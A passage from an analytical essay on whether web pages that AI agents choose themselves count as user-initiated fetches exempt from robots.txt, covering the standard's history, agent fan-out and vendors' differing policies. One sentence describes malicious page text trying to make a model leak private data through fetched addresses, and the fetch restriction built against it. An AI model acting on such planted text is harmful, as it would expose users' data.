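# Whether web fetches that an AI agent chooses itself still count as user-initiated

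## What robots.txt asks of crawlers and not of browsers

Robots.txt is a text file in which a website's owner lists the parts of the site that automated programs should stay out of. The convention dates from 1994 and is meant for crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages automatically, typically by following links, to build a search index, an archive or, more recently, a training set for an AI model. Compliance is voluntary. Nobody expects a person's browser to check the file, because someone who clicks on a link is reading the site rather than crawling it.

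AI assistants send page requests that don't fit the description of either a crawler or a browser well. One user might paste a link into a chat window and ask for a summary, and the assistant fetches that page and stops. Another might ask which heat pumps suit an old stone house, without naming a website. The assistant then works as an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop and chooses each search, fetch or click until it judges the task done. It runs several searches and opens pages on forty sites. Both users asked for something, but only the first chose the page to fetch. The second may never learn which pages the agent opened.

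Several vendors (the companies that run the agents and, usually, the servers that fetch pages for them) class both kinds of request as user-initiated. They attribute the fetch to the person's request rather than to their own crawling, so they treat it like a browser request, exempt from robots.txt. This is easy to accept for the pasted link but much less obvious for the forty sites. The written rules help less than one might hope, because they were drafted with search engines and link checkers in mind.

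### What a server learns from a request

Every page view starts with a client, which is any program that connects to a server to send it requests. The client requests a page, and the server returns the page or an error code. In *HTTP Semantics*, the current standard for these messages, Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke give an example in which curl, a command-line download tool, requests the file /hello.txt from www.example.com. It identifies itself as curl/7.64.1 in a line of the request called the User-Agent header.

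Servers use the User-Agent header to work around known bugs, tailor pages and count which browsers visit. Client software should send it unless configured not to, but nothing in the exchange verifies the name, so a scraper can send the string of an ordinary browser. According to http.dev's *user agent*, a reference entry for web developers, a block that relies on the string alone stops only clients that identify themselves accurately. Published address lists and message signatures give servers ways to check a client's identity.

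No line of the request records who chose the address. This is by design, as Fielding and colleagues explain, because a server need not know a client's purpose and can treat each request in isolation. The closest thing to such a record is the Referer header (misspelled in the standard), where a browser may give the page on which it found the link. When a person types an address or opens a bookmark, the browser has to omit the header or send "about:blank". But a missing header is not reliable evidence of a human choice, because browsers also withhold it for privacy and some intermediaries strip it out.

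So a site that receives one of the forty requests gets much the same information as the site behind the pasted link: an address, a self-declared name, and the network location the request came from. Only the vendor can know whether a user picked the page.

### How the file works, and why Koster proposed it

A robots.txt file sits at a fixed address at the top level of a site and consists of short groups of rules. Three lines are enough for one group:

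```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/index.html
```

The first line names the crawler the group applies to. ExampleBot should stay out of /archive/ except for the index page, which it may fetch because the longest matching rule takes precedence. It may also fetch anything that no rule matches, which here is the rest of the site. A crawler that finds no group under its own name follows the group marked with an asterisk, if there is one. The name in the file should also appear in the crawler's User-Agent header, so that a site owner who sees ExampleBot in the server log knows which name to use in robots.txt.

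*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309), the 2022 standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, allows a crawler to fetch anything on a site if the server reports that it has no robots.txt file. If the server itself is failing, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. The standard states that its rules are "not a form of access authorization" and that an owner who needs to keep visitors out should require a login or something comparable.

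Calvano, in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, examined the July 2025 data of the HTTP Archive, a monthly survey of millions of websites, and found a working robots.txt file on about 12.2 million sites, 94% of the total. Of those files, 97.4% had at least one rule for the asterisk group, which applies to crawlers the file doesn't name. The group therefore covers a vendor's new fetcher (the program that requests pages for the vendor) even if no site owner has heard of it, provided that the fetcher counts as a crawler.

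Martijn Koster came up with the idea for robots.txt when automated clients were overwhelming a website he ran, according to Illyes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. In *Important*, a message to the www-talk mailing list on 25 February, Koster (1994) proposed a standard that would need no change to servers, clients or protocols. He wrote that robots caused people grief but also provided very useful services, and he did not want a debate about whether they were good or bad.

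By 30 June most of the robot authors on a dedicated mailing list had agreed on a text, which survives as The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994). Its introduction lists the incidents that prompted it. Some robots had swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others had crawled very deep trees of generated pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote.

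A single agent that opens one page on each of forty sites doesn't swamp any of them, which is a fair point for the vendors, though many users' agents together might. But the complaint was also that robots visited places that were unsuitable for them, however slowly they went. In *ANNOUNCE*, his July message presenting the agreed text, Koster (1994) adds that an owner may simply not want to serve robots. From the start, then, an owner could exclude automated visitors without showing any damage.

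Robots.txt lasted surprisingly well for a voluntary rule with no enforcement. Hardie (2024), in *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions*, attributes this partly to the other remedies that site owners had, such as blocking a crawler's network addresses or feeding it garbage, and partly to mutual interest, since sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent them. But the original text was ambiguous and different crawlers applied it differently, as Song, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recount in *ai.txt*. In 2019 Google began the effort that led to RFC 9309, which added a formal grammar and instructions for handling errors and caching but did not revisit who should obey the rule.

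### "Automated clients"

Koster and colleagues address their rules to "automatic clients known as crawlers", and write in the introduction that "Crawlers are automated clients." They mention search engines as an example of such clients rather than as the definition. They mention a browser once, as an example of a client "that displays the content of a web page".

The robots.txt standard contains no exception for browsers or for user-initiated fetches. Browsers fall outside its rules only because they are not crawlers. A vendor that wants its fetcher to fall outside them too must therefore argue that the fetcher is not an automated client in the standard's sense.

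The robots.txt standard doesn't define "automated". Taken literally, the word would cover every browser, since software composes and sends the request after each click. Presumably it means software that sends requests without a person acting on each one. On that reading, the rules more or less exclude an agent opening a link the user pasted, but they cover an agent visiting forty sites it chose itself. This reading is an inference, and a vendor could answer that the inconvenience described in the standard is crawlers visiting "the entirety of their URI space", meaning every address on a site, and that opening one article comes nowhere near it. The text does not rule this answer out, although it doesn't limit the rules to crawlers that visit everything.

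### Koster's two reasons for leaving browsers out

Koster (1996) gives an older and more detailed definition in *FAQ again*, a list of frequently asked questions about robots. He defines a robot as a program that "automatically traverses the Web's hypertext structure" by retrieving a document and then, recursively, all the documents to which it refers. He says normal browsers are not robots because they are "operated by a human" and "don't automatically retrieve ...".

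Humans operated the browsers of 1996, and those browsers didn't follow links on their own, so nobody had to ask which of the two traits set browsers apart from crawlers. But a program can have one trait without the other. A script that downloads the same weather page every morning follows no links, and no human operates it. With the heat-pump question, a human gave the agent the task and may even be watching, yet the agent opens document after document without further instruction.

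Whether the agent is "operated by a human" depends on how loosely one reads the phrase. Koster notes elsewhere in the FAQ that robots are also operated by humans, who make mistakes in configuring them. If starting a program were enough, robots would qualify too, and the phrase would not distinguish them from browsers. For browsers he must have meant closer control, probably a person choosing each page. By that measure, the agent meets neither criterion, while the pasted link largely meets both.

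Selectivity alone does not take an agent outside the definition of a robot. Vendors could reply that an agent does not retrieve *all* the documents a page refers to, since it reads the search results and opens only the promising ones. But Koster had already covered something similar. He counted a program as a robot even if it "applies some heuristic to the selection and order of documents" and spreads its requests over a long time, and he kept that clause in *A Method for Web Robots Control* (Koster, 1996), a draft standard from December 1996. He was thinking of crawl strategies rather than language models judging relevance, but a model's guess about which result to open is still a heuristic for selection in the ordinary sense of the words.

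The recursion requirement is a better defence for agents. An agent that opens ten search results and follows no links inside them has gone only one step from the results page, and the definition doesn't make clear whether one step counts as traversing the web's structure. Agents that go on to follow links within the pages are harder to defend this way. RFC 9309 has no recursion requirement. It mentions following links only as something search engines do, "for instance", and any automated client counts as a crawler.

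The parenthesis about inline images means that a browser may fetch some things nobody clicked on. The page's author chose those images, and a reader who opens the page gets them as part of it. A vendor might argue that the forty pages are to the answer what the images are to the page, but the comparison fails because the agent itself picked those pages from everything its searches returned.

An agent also has little claim to an exemption from robots.txt just because it works for somebody. Koster's list of what robots were for included checking links and monitoring "What's New" pages, and he made no exception for these jobs, though a person could easily have run them for their own benefit.

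### Why the phrase "user agent" settles nothing

Some of the confusion comes from the word "agent". In everyday use a user agent is a browser, and Koster used the term in nearly that way, for programs that "perform networking tasks for a user", with Netscape's browser as an example. An AI agent fits that description. It also resembles what he called an intelligent agent, which helps a user choose a product or find things, and in one respect his autonomous agent, which decides for itself what to do. He could distinguish these types in 1996 because intelligent agents had "generally little to do with networking".

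In section 3.5 of the HTTP standard, Fielding and colleagues define a user agent much more broadly, as "any of the various client programs that initiate a request". Their examples include browsers, spiders (another name for crawlers), command-line tools, billboard screens, bathroom scales and light bulbs. "Being a user agent does not imply that there is a human user" interacting with the software at the time of the request, and many user agents run in the background and save their results for later. SuikaWiki's *HTTP利用者エージェント*, a Japanese reference page on the term, reproduces the wording of earlier versions of the standard, which included spiders as far back as HTTP/1.0 in 1996.

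Robots.txt itself follows the wide usage. The line that begins "User-agent:" exists to hold the names of crawlers.

A vendor that calls its fetcher a user agent is right by the HTTP definition, but that definition also covers Googlebot, Google's search crawler, which robots.txt plainly covers. The label therefore doesn't settle whether the fetcher should obey the file. If the vendor means "user agent" in the everyday sense, as a kind of browser, it assumes the point in dispute. Site owners can't show that the fetcher falls outside the HTTP definition by pointing out that nobody was at the keyboard when the request arrived, because the definition doesn't require a person to be present.

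## How AI agents choose what to fetch, from one pasted address to dozens of sites

Koster's test for a browser was whether a person chose each page. An AI agent reaches a page through a series of choices, and the user makes only some of them. The model makes most of the others, but it depends on the results a search index returns and the links page authors include.

### The agent loop

When a household asks an assistant what rebates it could get on a heat pump, the model first decides whether to look anything up. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that its model can choose whether to search, depending on the prompt. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a feature that lets the company's Claude models open web pages, gives an example of each outcome. A request to summarise an article at a given address triggers a fetch, while a general question about good practice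 in designing programming interfaces is answered without one.

If the model searches, it writes the queries, and they can go well beyond what the user typed. Google gives site owners the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search at the same time for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them, even though the user mentioned neither herbicides nor a wish to avoid them. Google calls this query fan-out. The term fan-out also covers opening many of the results, which usually follows.

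A search index returns a ranked list of pages for each query, and the ranking affects what the agent reads. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search, over academic PDFs and personal blogs that were more authoritative but ranked lower. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the agents' prompts in response. So the vendor has some influence over which pages an agent opens, through instructions that the user didn't write.

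Products differ in how much the model chooses for itself. Microsoft offers developers a fast mode in which the model passes the user's query straight to the search tool and relies on the top-ranked sources, so the search ranking largely determines which sources are used. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, instead analyses the results and decides whether to keep searching. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page from the results and search for text within it.

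Once an agent has opened a page, it can choose among the links that the page's author supplied. Anthropic doesn't let its fetch tool open an address that Claude has made up. Under the rule, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, the address must already have appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, in the output of the developer's own tools, or in the results of an earlier search or fetch. Otherwise malicious text on a page could get the model to send private data to an attacker's server by putting it in an address. Willison had hoped for a stricter rule that allowed only addresses from the user's prompts. Under the actual rule, it's possible that none of the addresses Claude opens came from the user.

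Finally, the model decides when to stop searching, within limits set by the vendor or a developer. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent combines the findings and then either finishes or requests more research. Early versions kept going after they had enough results, and some searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Because the agents judged poorly how much effort a question needed, Anthropic added guidelines to their prompts. OpenAI by default caps how much search content one run can return, but developers can lift the cap for research that needs many pages.

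An agent can also search different sources each time it is given the same question. Anthropic notes that from identical starting points, one agent might search three sources and another ten, and both might reach a good answer. Even a user who knew the system well couldn't list in advance the pages it would open.

### Six requests about a heat-pump rebate

The household could ask the assistant about its problem in at least six ways, which leave different choices to the model. The fetch counts below are illustrative.

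When someone pastes in the address of the state energy office's rebate page and asks for a summary, the agent makes one fetch moments later, of the page that person picked.

In the named-site case, the user asks what the energy office's website says about heat pumps without specifying a page. The agent might open three pages before it finds the right one. OpenAI's *Web search* records a real example from 10 September 2026. The prompt asked an agent to search NASA's website for why Mars looks red, and the agent found NASA's "Mars Facts" page and cited it in the answer.

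The household asks an open question that names no site, such as how large the heat-pump rebate is in its state. The agent runs one query and opens two results, perhaps the energy office's page and an installer's blog.

Fan-out starts with something broader, such as which heat pump would cost the household least after all rebates. The model splits this into six queries, on state rebates, utility rebates, income limits, eligible models, installation prices and whether rebates can be combined. It opens five results for each query, which makes 30 pages, and follows two links from each of those, which adds 60:

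```
6 queries × 5 results × (1 page + 2 links) = 90 fetches
```

The household named none of the 90 addresses. The count assumes that no page turns up twice, but real searches on such closely related topics would overlap. It also depends heavily on how far the agent follows links. If the agent also opened two links from each of the 60 linked pages, the same question would lead to 120 more fetches, for a total of 210.

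In an unattended long task, the household asks the assistant to find every rebate the household qualifies for, compare local installers and draft the applications by evening. Everyone then goes to work, so some fetches happen hours after anyone last looked at the screen. A lead agent may divide the job among subagents, which each handle one part. The lead agent writes their instructions, so the subagent that compares installers works from another model's description of the job and may not see the household's own words.

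A standing task runs repeatedly. The household asks to hear whenever a new rebate opens, and the assistant searches every morning until someone cancels the task. At five pages a run, that one typed request leads to 150 fetches in a 30-day month and 1,825 in a year.

| Case | Who fixes the address | Who fixes the site | Who fixes the number of fetches | Who or what fixes the moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
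| Pasted address | User | User | User (one page) | User, by sending the request |
| Named site | Model, from search results or the site's links | User | Model | User, to within seconds or minutes |
| Open question | Model, from the index's ranked results | Model and index | Model | User, to within seconds or minutes |
| Fan-out | Model, from results and from links that page authors supply | Model, index and page authors | Model, within the vendor's limits | User starts it; model times each fetch over the following minutes |
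| Unattended long task | Lead agent and subagents | Lead agent and subagents, unless the user sets limits | Lead agent and subagents, within the vendor's limits | Agents, up to hours after the request |
| Standing task | Model, afresh on each run, unless the user gave an address | Model, unless the user named a site | Model on each run, multiplied by the schedule | A schedule or an outside event |

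The rows are ordered roughly from most to least user control, but they don't form a single scale. If the household asks the assistant to check one rebate page every morning, the household has chosen the address, as in the first row, but nobody is present when the fetch happens, as in the last row. A vendor or site owner who wants to draw a line in the table has to say which column it depends on.

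Users can also control some of these choices. In ChatGPT's deep research mode, which produces long reports with citations, the user can edit the research plan before the work begins and interrupt it later, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. The user can also restrict the research to listed sites, which makes a fan-out more like the named-site case, though with many pages. Another setting prioritizes the listed sites but leaves the rest of the web open.

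In ChatGPT's cloud browser, which the agent operates for longer tasks, the agent by default asks for the user's approval before it visits a new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The user therefore shares in choosing the site, but the agent still suggests it, and the approval covers the whole website. Someone who leaves for work during a task would come home to find it stalled, waiting for approval, so they have some reason to change the setting. They can instead have ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or they can allow every website, which OpenAI advises against.

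### How far current products fan out

Vendors publish figures for their research products, but the figures measure different things. Google says that AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, divides a question into subtopics and searches for them simultaneously. Google's 2025 announcement, *AI in Search*, says that Deep Search, a more thorough option within AI Mode, "can issue hundreds of searches". According to the May 2026 version of Google's *Use Deep Search in AI Mode for in-depth research*, Deep Search browses "hundreds of sites" and usually takes about five minutes. Hundreds of searches could lead to many more sites than that or far fewer, and neither figure is a count of pages.

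This kind of search is now widely used. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* reported that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users a year after its debut. Most of them presumably never start a Deep Search, which is for subscribers, but AI Mode's ordinary answers also use fan-out.

OpenAI advertises deep research as drawing on "hundreds of sources across the web". It tells developers that an agent often consults more sources than its answer cites, and developers can request the full list. A person who clicks on every citation may still miss some of the pages the agent used.

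OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that operated a browser for the user, and now directs people to ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, subscribers had between 40 and 400 messages a month, depending on the plan. Only the initial request counted towards the limit, so a task used one message whether it opened one page or a hundred. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the July announcement of ChatGPT Work, describes an agent that can work on a project for hours by breaking it into smaller steps. The number of pages it opens could vary widely between tasks of the same length.

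Anthropic's June 2025 account of its Research feature is the most detailed. In the feature's prompts, Anthropic suggests one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each (20 to 60 in total) for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. If each subagent in a complex project also made 10 to 15 calls, the total would exceed 100, so the heat-pump example's 90 fetches would fall between a comparison and a complex project. But a tool call can be a search instead of a page fetch, and Research also searches documents in the user's own accounts, so the number of web pages fetched could be well below the number of calls.

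These are guidelines in a prompt, not measurements, and they date from an earlier generation of models. Anthropic has the lead agent start three to five subagents in parallel, each of which uses three or more tools at once. The published prompt that Willison quotes gives three subagents as typical. Before Anthropic added guidelines on effort, agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query.

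Vendors have reasons both to limit fan-out and to encourage it. Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as a chat, and the vendor pays to process them. But on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also reports that when asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, a system with subagents found the answers by dividing up the work, while a single agent searching step by step failed. If reading more tends to produce better answers, vendors will probably let agents read more as the cost falls.

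A standing task repeats its fetches every time it runs. In May 2026, Google announced information agents, which work in the background around the clock, checking blogs, news sites and social posts for changes relevant to a user's question. Someone looking for an apartment lists the requirements once, and the agent keeps scanning for listings. 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026) reported on 12 June that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were beginning to get the agents.

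In November 2026, OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* limited recurring tasks to one run per day for free users and one per hour for paying users, with up to 15 active tasks on the largest plans. Fifteen hourly tasks would make 360 runs a day, each with as many searches and fetches as the model judges necessary. Other tasks start when something happens in a connected Gmail, Slack or GitHub account, up to 720 times a day. Someone who emails the user can therefore trigger the agent, probably without knowing that it exists.

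A standing task can begin without the user asking for it. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update. That update summarises financial data and may not involve opening any web pages, but a vendor could set up a web-monitoring task in the same way.

### Live pages and stored ones

A search on the household's behalf may not send any request to the energy office's server. Google's AI answers draw on pages in its existing search index, and only indexed pages can appear in them. Googlebot fetched those pages earlier, subject to robots.txt and not for any particular user. Deep Search "browses" hundreds of sites, which could mean requesting pages from all of them or reading stored copies.

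Other vendors let developers choose. OpenAI's search tool has live access by default, but a developer can restrict it to stored content. In Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the default is stored content. Its separate Search and Fetch operations both use an index and a cache of web content that AWS hosts, so a "fetch" can take place without the website receiving a request. If the cache has no copy of a page, the user may get a notice that it is missing or an answer based on whatever else the model has.

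The 90 pages in the heat-pump example could therefore have required 90 requests to websites, none, or some number in between if the agent searched an index and then opened the promising results live. The vendors' claim to be exempt from robots.txt concerns the live requests. A stored copy came from an earlier crawl or fetch, and it can be reused for people other than the one who asked.

### The vendor's server and the user's browser

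A live request can come from the vendor's computers or from the user's. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so it keeps working after the user has closed a laptop or turned off a phone. It uses its own cookies and sign-ins, not those on the user's device. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, each request carries a cryptographic signature that a website can check against published keys to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT. A site can use this to let the agent in or turn it away, and OpenAI warns users that a site may block the cloud browser while working normally in their own browser.

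With browser-side fetching, the agent operates a browser on the user's machine. OpenAI, which is retiring its standalone browser, Atlas, has included a browser in its desktop app since July 2026, and an extension puts ChatGPT in the sidebar of Google's Chrome. These requests would ordinarily come from the user's network address, and an agent working in the user's everyday browser can use the cookies and sign-ins already there. Google tells site owners that browser agents may examine screenshots, the page's code structure and the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that screen readers use. The agent does much of this examination after the page has loaded, so the site may have trouble telling its visit from the user's.

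Where a request comes from doesn't reliably show who chose the page, though it may matter legally. A vendor's server may well fetch the pasted link, even though the household chose the address and when to fetch it. An agent in the household's own Chrome could open all 90 pages of the fan-out, and to the websites those visits might look like a person reading about heat pumps.

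## What AI companies call user-initiated, and the argument behind it

Well before it had AI agents, Google exempted a program called Feedfetcher from robots.txt on the grounds that it acts for users. The program retrieves RSS and Atom feeds, which are files that list a site's newest items so that software can check for changes. Google's *Feedfetcher*, a help page for site owners, says the program ignores robots.txt because it "behaves as a direct agent of the human user, not as a robot". Google was already using that phrase when the users were people who had added a feed to their Google homepage.

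The user acts once, by adding the feed. Feedfetcher then refreshes it periodically, on average no more than once an hour for most sites. At that rate, one person's click leads to 24 fetches a day. To save bandwidth, Feedfetcher makes a single request for everyone who follows the same feed. The subscribers may all be asleep at the time, and none of them asked for that particular fetch.

"Direct agent" is a generous description of Feedfetcher, but the exemption is fairly easy to accept. Google points out that Feedfetcher, unlike a normal crawler, doesn't look for links and fetches only URLs that users provide. Sites also publish feeds so that programs will keep checking them, although Google doesn't make this argument. Feedfetcher is a precedent for exempting fetches that nobody is waiting for, but not fetches of pages that no user named.

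### Google-Agent joins the list

Google now groups Feedfetcher with its other "user-triggered fetchers", which it says generally ignore robots.txt because "the fetch was requested by a user". This is literally true of most fetchers on the list. Google Messages fetches a URL that someone has sent in a chat, to make a preview of the link. Pinpoint, a tool for searching collections of documents, requests individual URLs that its users specified. Google added NotebookLM, a research notebook, to the list in October 2025. Its entry is also limited to individual URLs that users have provided as sources, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google NotebookLM To User-Triggered Fetchers* (2025) records.

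On 20 March 2026, Google added an entry for Google-Agent, the name used by agents on its own servers that "navigate the web and perform actions upon user request". The entry doesn't require the user to supply an address or name a site. Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* interprets it as covering someone who asks an assistant to research a product or compare options across websites, which would include fan-out. An agent that browses for hours while the user is out is also acting on a user's request, so the wording can also cover long unattended tasks. It doesn't clearly exclude standing tasks either.

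Google justified this with the same sentence before it listed Google-Agent, using site verification and fetching an RSS feed as examples, and kept the sentence in the November 2026 version of the list. But with Google-Agent, the user requests a task and the agent requests the fetches. AI Mode answers from Google's stored index, so this change affects less of Google's traffic than it might seem to.

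### Perplexity's step from a URL to a question

Perplexity, an AI search company, publicly made the same extension and gave reasons for it. In 2024, heise online's *Crawler without limits* reported, citing tests by the magazine Wired, that the company was not following robots.txt. Perplexity's defence then concerned a user who supplies a specific URL. That defence fits a pasted address and, less clearly, a standing task on one page the user named, but it doesn't fit an open-ended question.

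By August 2025, Perplexity had broadened its defense to cover fetches for which the user names neither a page nor a site. *Agents or Bots?*, its post that month, gives the example of a user who asks for the latest reviews of a new restaurant. The assistant "goes to the relevant websites", reads them and returns a summary. The post was a reply to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and disputed the accusation in the title of Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*.

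Perplexity contrasts such visits with those of crawlers, which go through millions of pages whether or not anyone asked for them. It writes that its own agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific", use the content immediately, and don't store it or train on it. The specific request went from being a URL in 2024 to being any question that needs current information a year later.

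The post cites Google's user-triggered fetchers as a precedent, giving the example of a page that Google fetches "because you asked for a preview". The precedent is narrower than the claim, because a preview starts from a link that somebody already has. Google-Agent would have been a closer match, but Google added it seven months after the post. Search Engine Journal reports that under Perplexity's current policy, robots.txt rules generally don't apply to Perplexity-User, the company's fetcher for user requests.

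### OpenAI and Meta change their wording

OpenAI made a similar change on 9 December 2025. Before then, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, OpenAI presented robots.txt as the way to manage all three of its user agents: GPTBot (which collects training data), OAI-SearchBot (which serves search) and ChatGPT-User. After the change, it named only GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. For ChatGPT-User, OpenAI now writes: "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply."

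PPC Land concludes that ChatGPT-User "will ignore" robots.txt, but OpenAI wrote only that the rules "may not apply", which allows for cases where they do apply without specifying them. Before the change, ChatGPT-User seems to have followed the file. In a test for its August 2025 post, Cloudflare saw it fetch robots.txt and stop when the rules disallowed it. Users presumably initiated those fetches as much as they do now. In the same revision, OpenAI widened its description of what the fetcher does to include custom versions of ChatGPT and connections to outside applications, but it didn't give this as its reason for changing the robots.txt wording.

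OpenAI says that when users ask ChatGPT a question, "it may visit a web page". That covers pasted addresses, named sites and open questions. It doesn't limit ChatGPT to one page, so it probably covers fan-out too. Whether it covers longer tasks is less clear, because in May 2026 OpenAI's list had no entry for ChatGPT's cloud browser and didn't mention scheduled tasks.

Meta's wording has changed more than OpenAI's. In 2024, Meta described Meta-ExternalFetcher as performing "user-initiated fetches of individual links" and said it sometimes bypassed robots.txt because users had initiated the fetches. By August 2026, Meta's description still included fetching individual links at a user's request, but it had added "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities", which includes helping AI navigate websites to complete tasks for users. Meta claimed the robots.txt exemption for both functions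 together.

An agent that navigates websites for a user could fall under any of the first five cases. But a company that evaluates its agents is doing its own work, possibly with no user involved, and none of the six cases covers this. Further down the same page, Meta still explains the exemption by saying that users requested the fetches. That reason applies to evaluation runs only if Meta's engineers count as users.

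### Vendors that obey the file anyway

Anthropic describes its fetcher in nearly the same terms as OpenAI but draws the opposite conclusion about robots.txt. It says that Claude may access websites as Claude-User when people ask it questions, and it calls these requests "user-initiated". But it also lists Claude-User as one of its three robots and promises to honour robots.txt for all of them. A site owner who disallows Claude-User stops Claude from retrieving the site's content in response to a user's query.

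This apparently also applies when the user pastes in the address. In May 2025, Willison tried the feature that opens links pasted into a chat. Claude fetched the pages as Claude-User and appeared to obey robots.txt. If robots.txt blocks Claude-User from a page, the user can still read it in a browser but can't have Claude fetch and summarise it.

Anthropic's commitment covers its crawlers and fetchers. The company deals separately with Claude-Agent, its name for browsers that Claude operates on Anthropic's servers to complete tasks. Known Agents' *What is Claude-Web?*, an entry in a directory of bots, describes Claude-Agent as a cloud browser for multi-step tasks, so a long unattended task may come under a different policy from an open-ended question.

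Mistral, a French AI company, writes that MistralAI-User is not for crawling the web "in any automatic fashion", and OpenAI says almost exactly the same about ChatGPT-User. Yet Mistral presents MistralAI-User as a robots.txt tag that governs which sites its users' requests can reach. So a user's request alone doesn't lead a vendor to ignore robots.txt. The vendor must also hold a certain view about what the file is for.

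xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published nothing to compare. No Hacks, in a survey of AI crawlers based on vendors' own documentation, found no official page for the Grok crawler. Botcrawl, another directory, lists an xAI-SearchBot that retrieves pages for Grok's answers, and marks its treatment of robots.txt as unconfirmed.

| Fetcher | What sets off a fetch, by the vendor's account | Cases the wording covers | Robots.txt |
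|---|---|---|---|
| Feedfetcher (Google) | A user adds the address of a feed | Standing task, with an address from the user | Ignores it |
| Google-Agent (Google) | A user requests an action | Pasted address to unattended long task; standing task arguably | Generally ignores it |
| Perplexity-User (Perplexity) | A user asks a question or sets a task | Pasted address to fan-out; long tasks probably | Rules generally don't apply |
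| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | A user asks a question | Pasted address to fan-out; long and standing tasks unclear | Rules "may not apply" |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher (Meta) | A user requests a link or sets a task, or Meta evaluates its agents | Pasted address to unattended long task, plus Meta's own testing | "May bypass" it |
| Claude-User (Anthropic) | A user asks a question | Pasted address to fan-out; hosted browser treated separately | Obeys it |
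| MistralAI-User (Mistral) | A user asks a question | Pasted address to fan-out | Presented as a working control |
| xAI's fetcher | No published account | Unknown | Unknown |

### The argument in four premises

None of the vendors sets out its reasoning in full. OpenAI compresses it into one sentence, and Perplexity's post comes closest to a complete version. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

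1. Robots.txt addresses automatic clients, not people's browsers.
2. A fetch is not automatic if a person's request set it off.
3. It makes no difference that software picked the address.
4. People may have software do what they could do by hand, and the software inherits their standing with the site.

If all four hold, robots.txt doesn't apply to any page that an agent opens to serve a user's request, including all 90 pages in the heat-pump fan-out.

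OpenAI states the second premise when it describes actions as "initiated by a user". Perplexity relies on the third when it moves from a question about a restaurant to "the relevant websites", but it doesn't argue for it. It does argue for the fourth, by comparing its assistant to a human one who looks things up for somebody. The third premise is unnecessary when the user pastes an address, because the user has picked the page, but the argument needs it when the user asks an open question. Premises 3 and 4 depend on how much the choice of address matters and how much a request delegates, and the first two can be tested without settling either question.

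### Does the file address only automatic clients?

Premise 1 is a fair reading of the standard, but it classifies programs, while premise 2 classifies individual fetches. ChatGPT-User may open a pasted link for one user and thirty search results for another. If the first fetch isn't automatic and the other thirty are, it's unclear whether ChatGPT-User is an automatic client.

The robots.txt standard doesn't help here, because a rule applies to a user-agent name and the vendor decides which fetches use that name. OpenAI and Anthropic already use different names for training, search and user requests. They could add another to separate URLs the user supplied from those the agent chose. Currently, a site owner can't write a rule for ChatGPT-User that allows links users paste but blocks pages the agent chooses.

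It also matters whether the owner has named the fetcher. Suppose that a site's only rule is for the asterisk group and that the owner wrote it years ago, thinking of search engines. A vendor can plausibly say that this owner never considered a program that opens a link for a reader. It can hardly say so about an owner who has written:

```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

This owner knows what the fetcher is and doesn't want it. Premise 1 then shows at most that the standard doesn't require the vendor to comply, which matters little because compliance is voluntary for crawlers too. Anthropic treats the equivalent rule as binding on Claude-User, so owners can evidently use the file to give such an instruction.

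Defenders could reply that robots.txt is the wrong tool for refusing a user's software, and that site owners have better ones. Google tells feed owners to return an error such as 404 or 410 to Feedfetcher. OpenAI publishes the network addresses that ChatGPT-User comes from, so a server can recognise and block it. This is a reasonable answer for a site with its own engineers, but it is less useful to someone who writes a blog on a hosted platform. Google advises such bloggers to contact their hosting service.

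The reply also concedes that the owner may refuse. If a 404 for ChatGPT-User is legitimate, the user's request doesn't entitle the fetcher to the page, and the disagreement is only about where an owner should put the refusal. Perplexity doesn't concede this. It objects to blocking assistants at all, arguing that this creates a "two-tiered internet" where people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of their tools. That is a serious worry about who controls the web, but it applies to every kind of block and has little to do with which fetchers robots.txt addresses.

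Perplexity also warns that a rule against automated tools serving users would cover email clients and web browsers. That would be true if the rule covered all software that acts for someone, but a rule limited to software that fetches pages without a person initiating each fetch would not affect ordinary browsing.

### When does a request set off a fetch?

A person starts almost every crawl. For example, an engineer types the command that starts GPTBot or writes the schedule it runs on. Vendors clearly don't mean to exempt GPTBot for that reason, so premise 2 needs a limit on which requests count.

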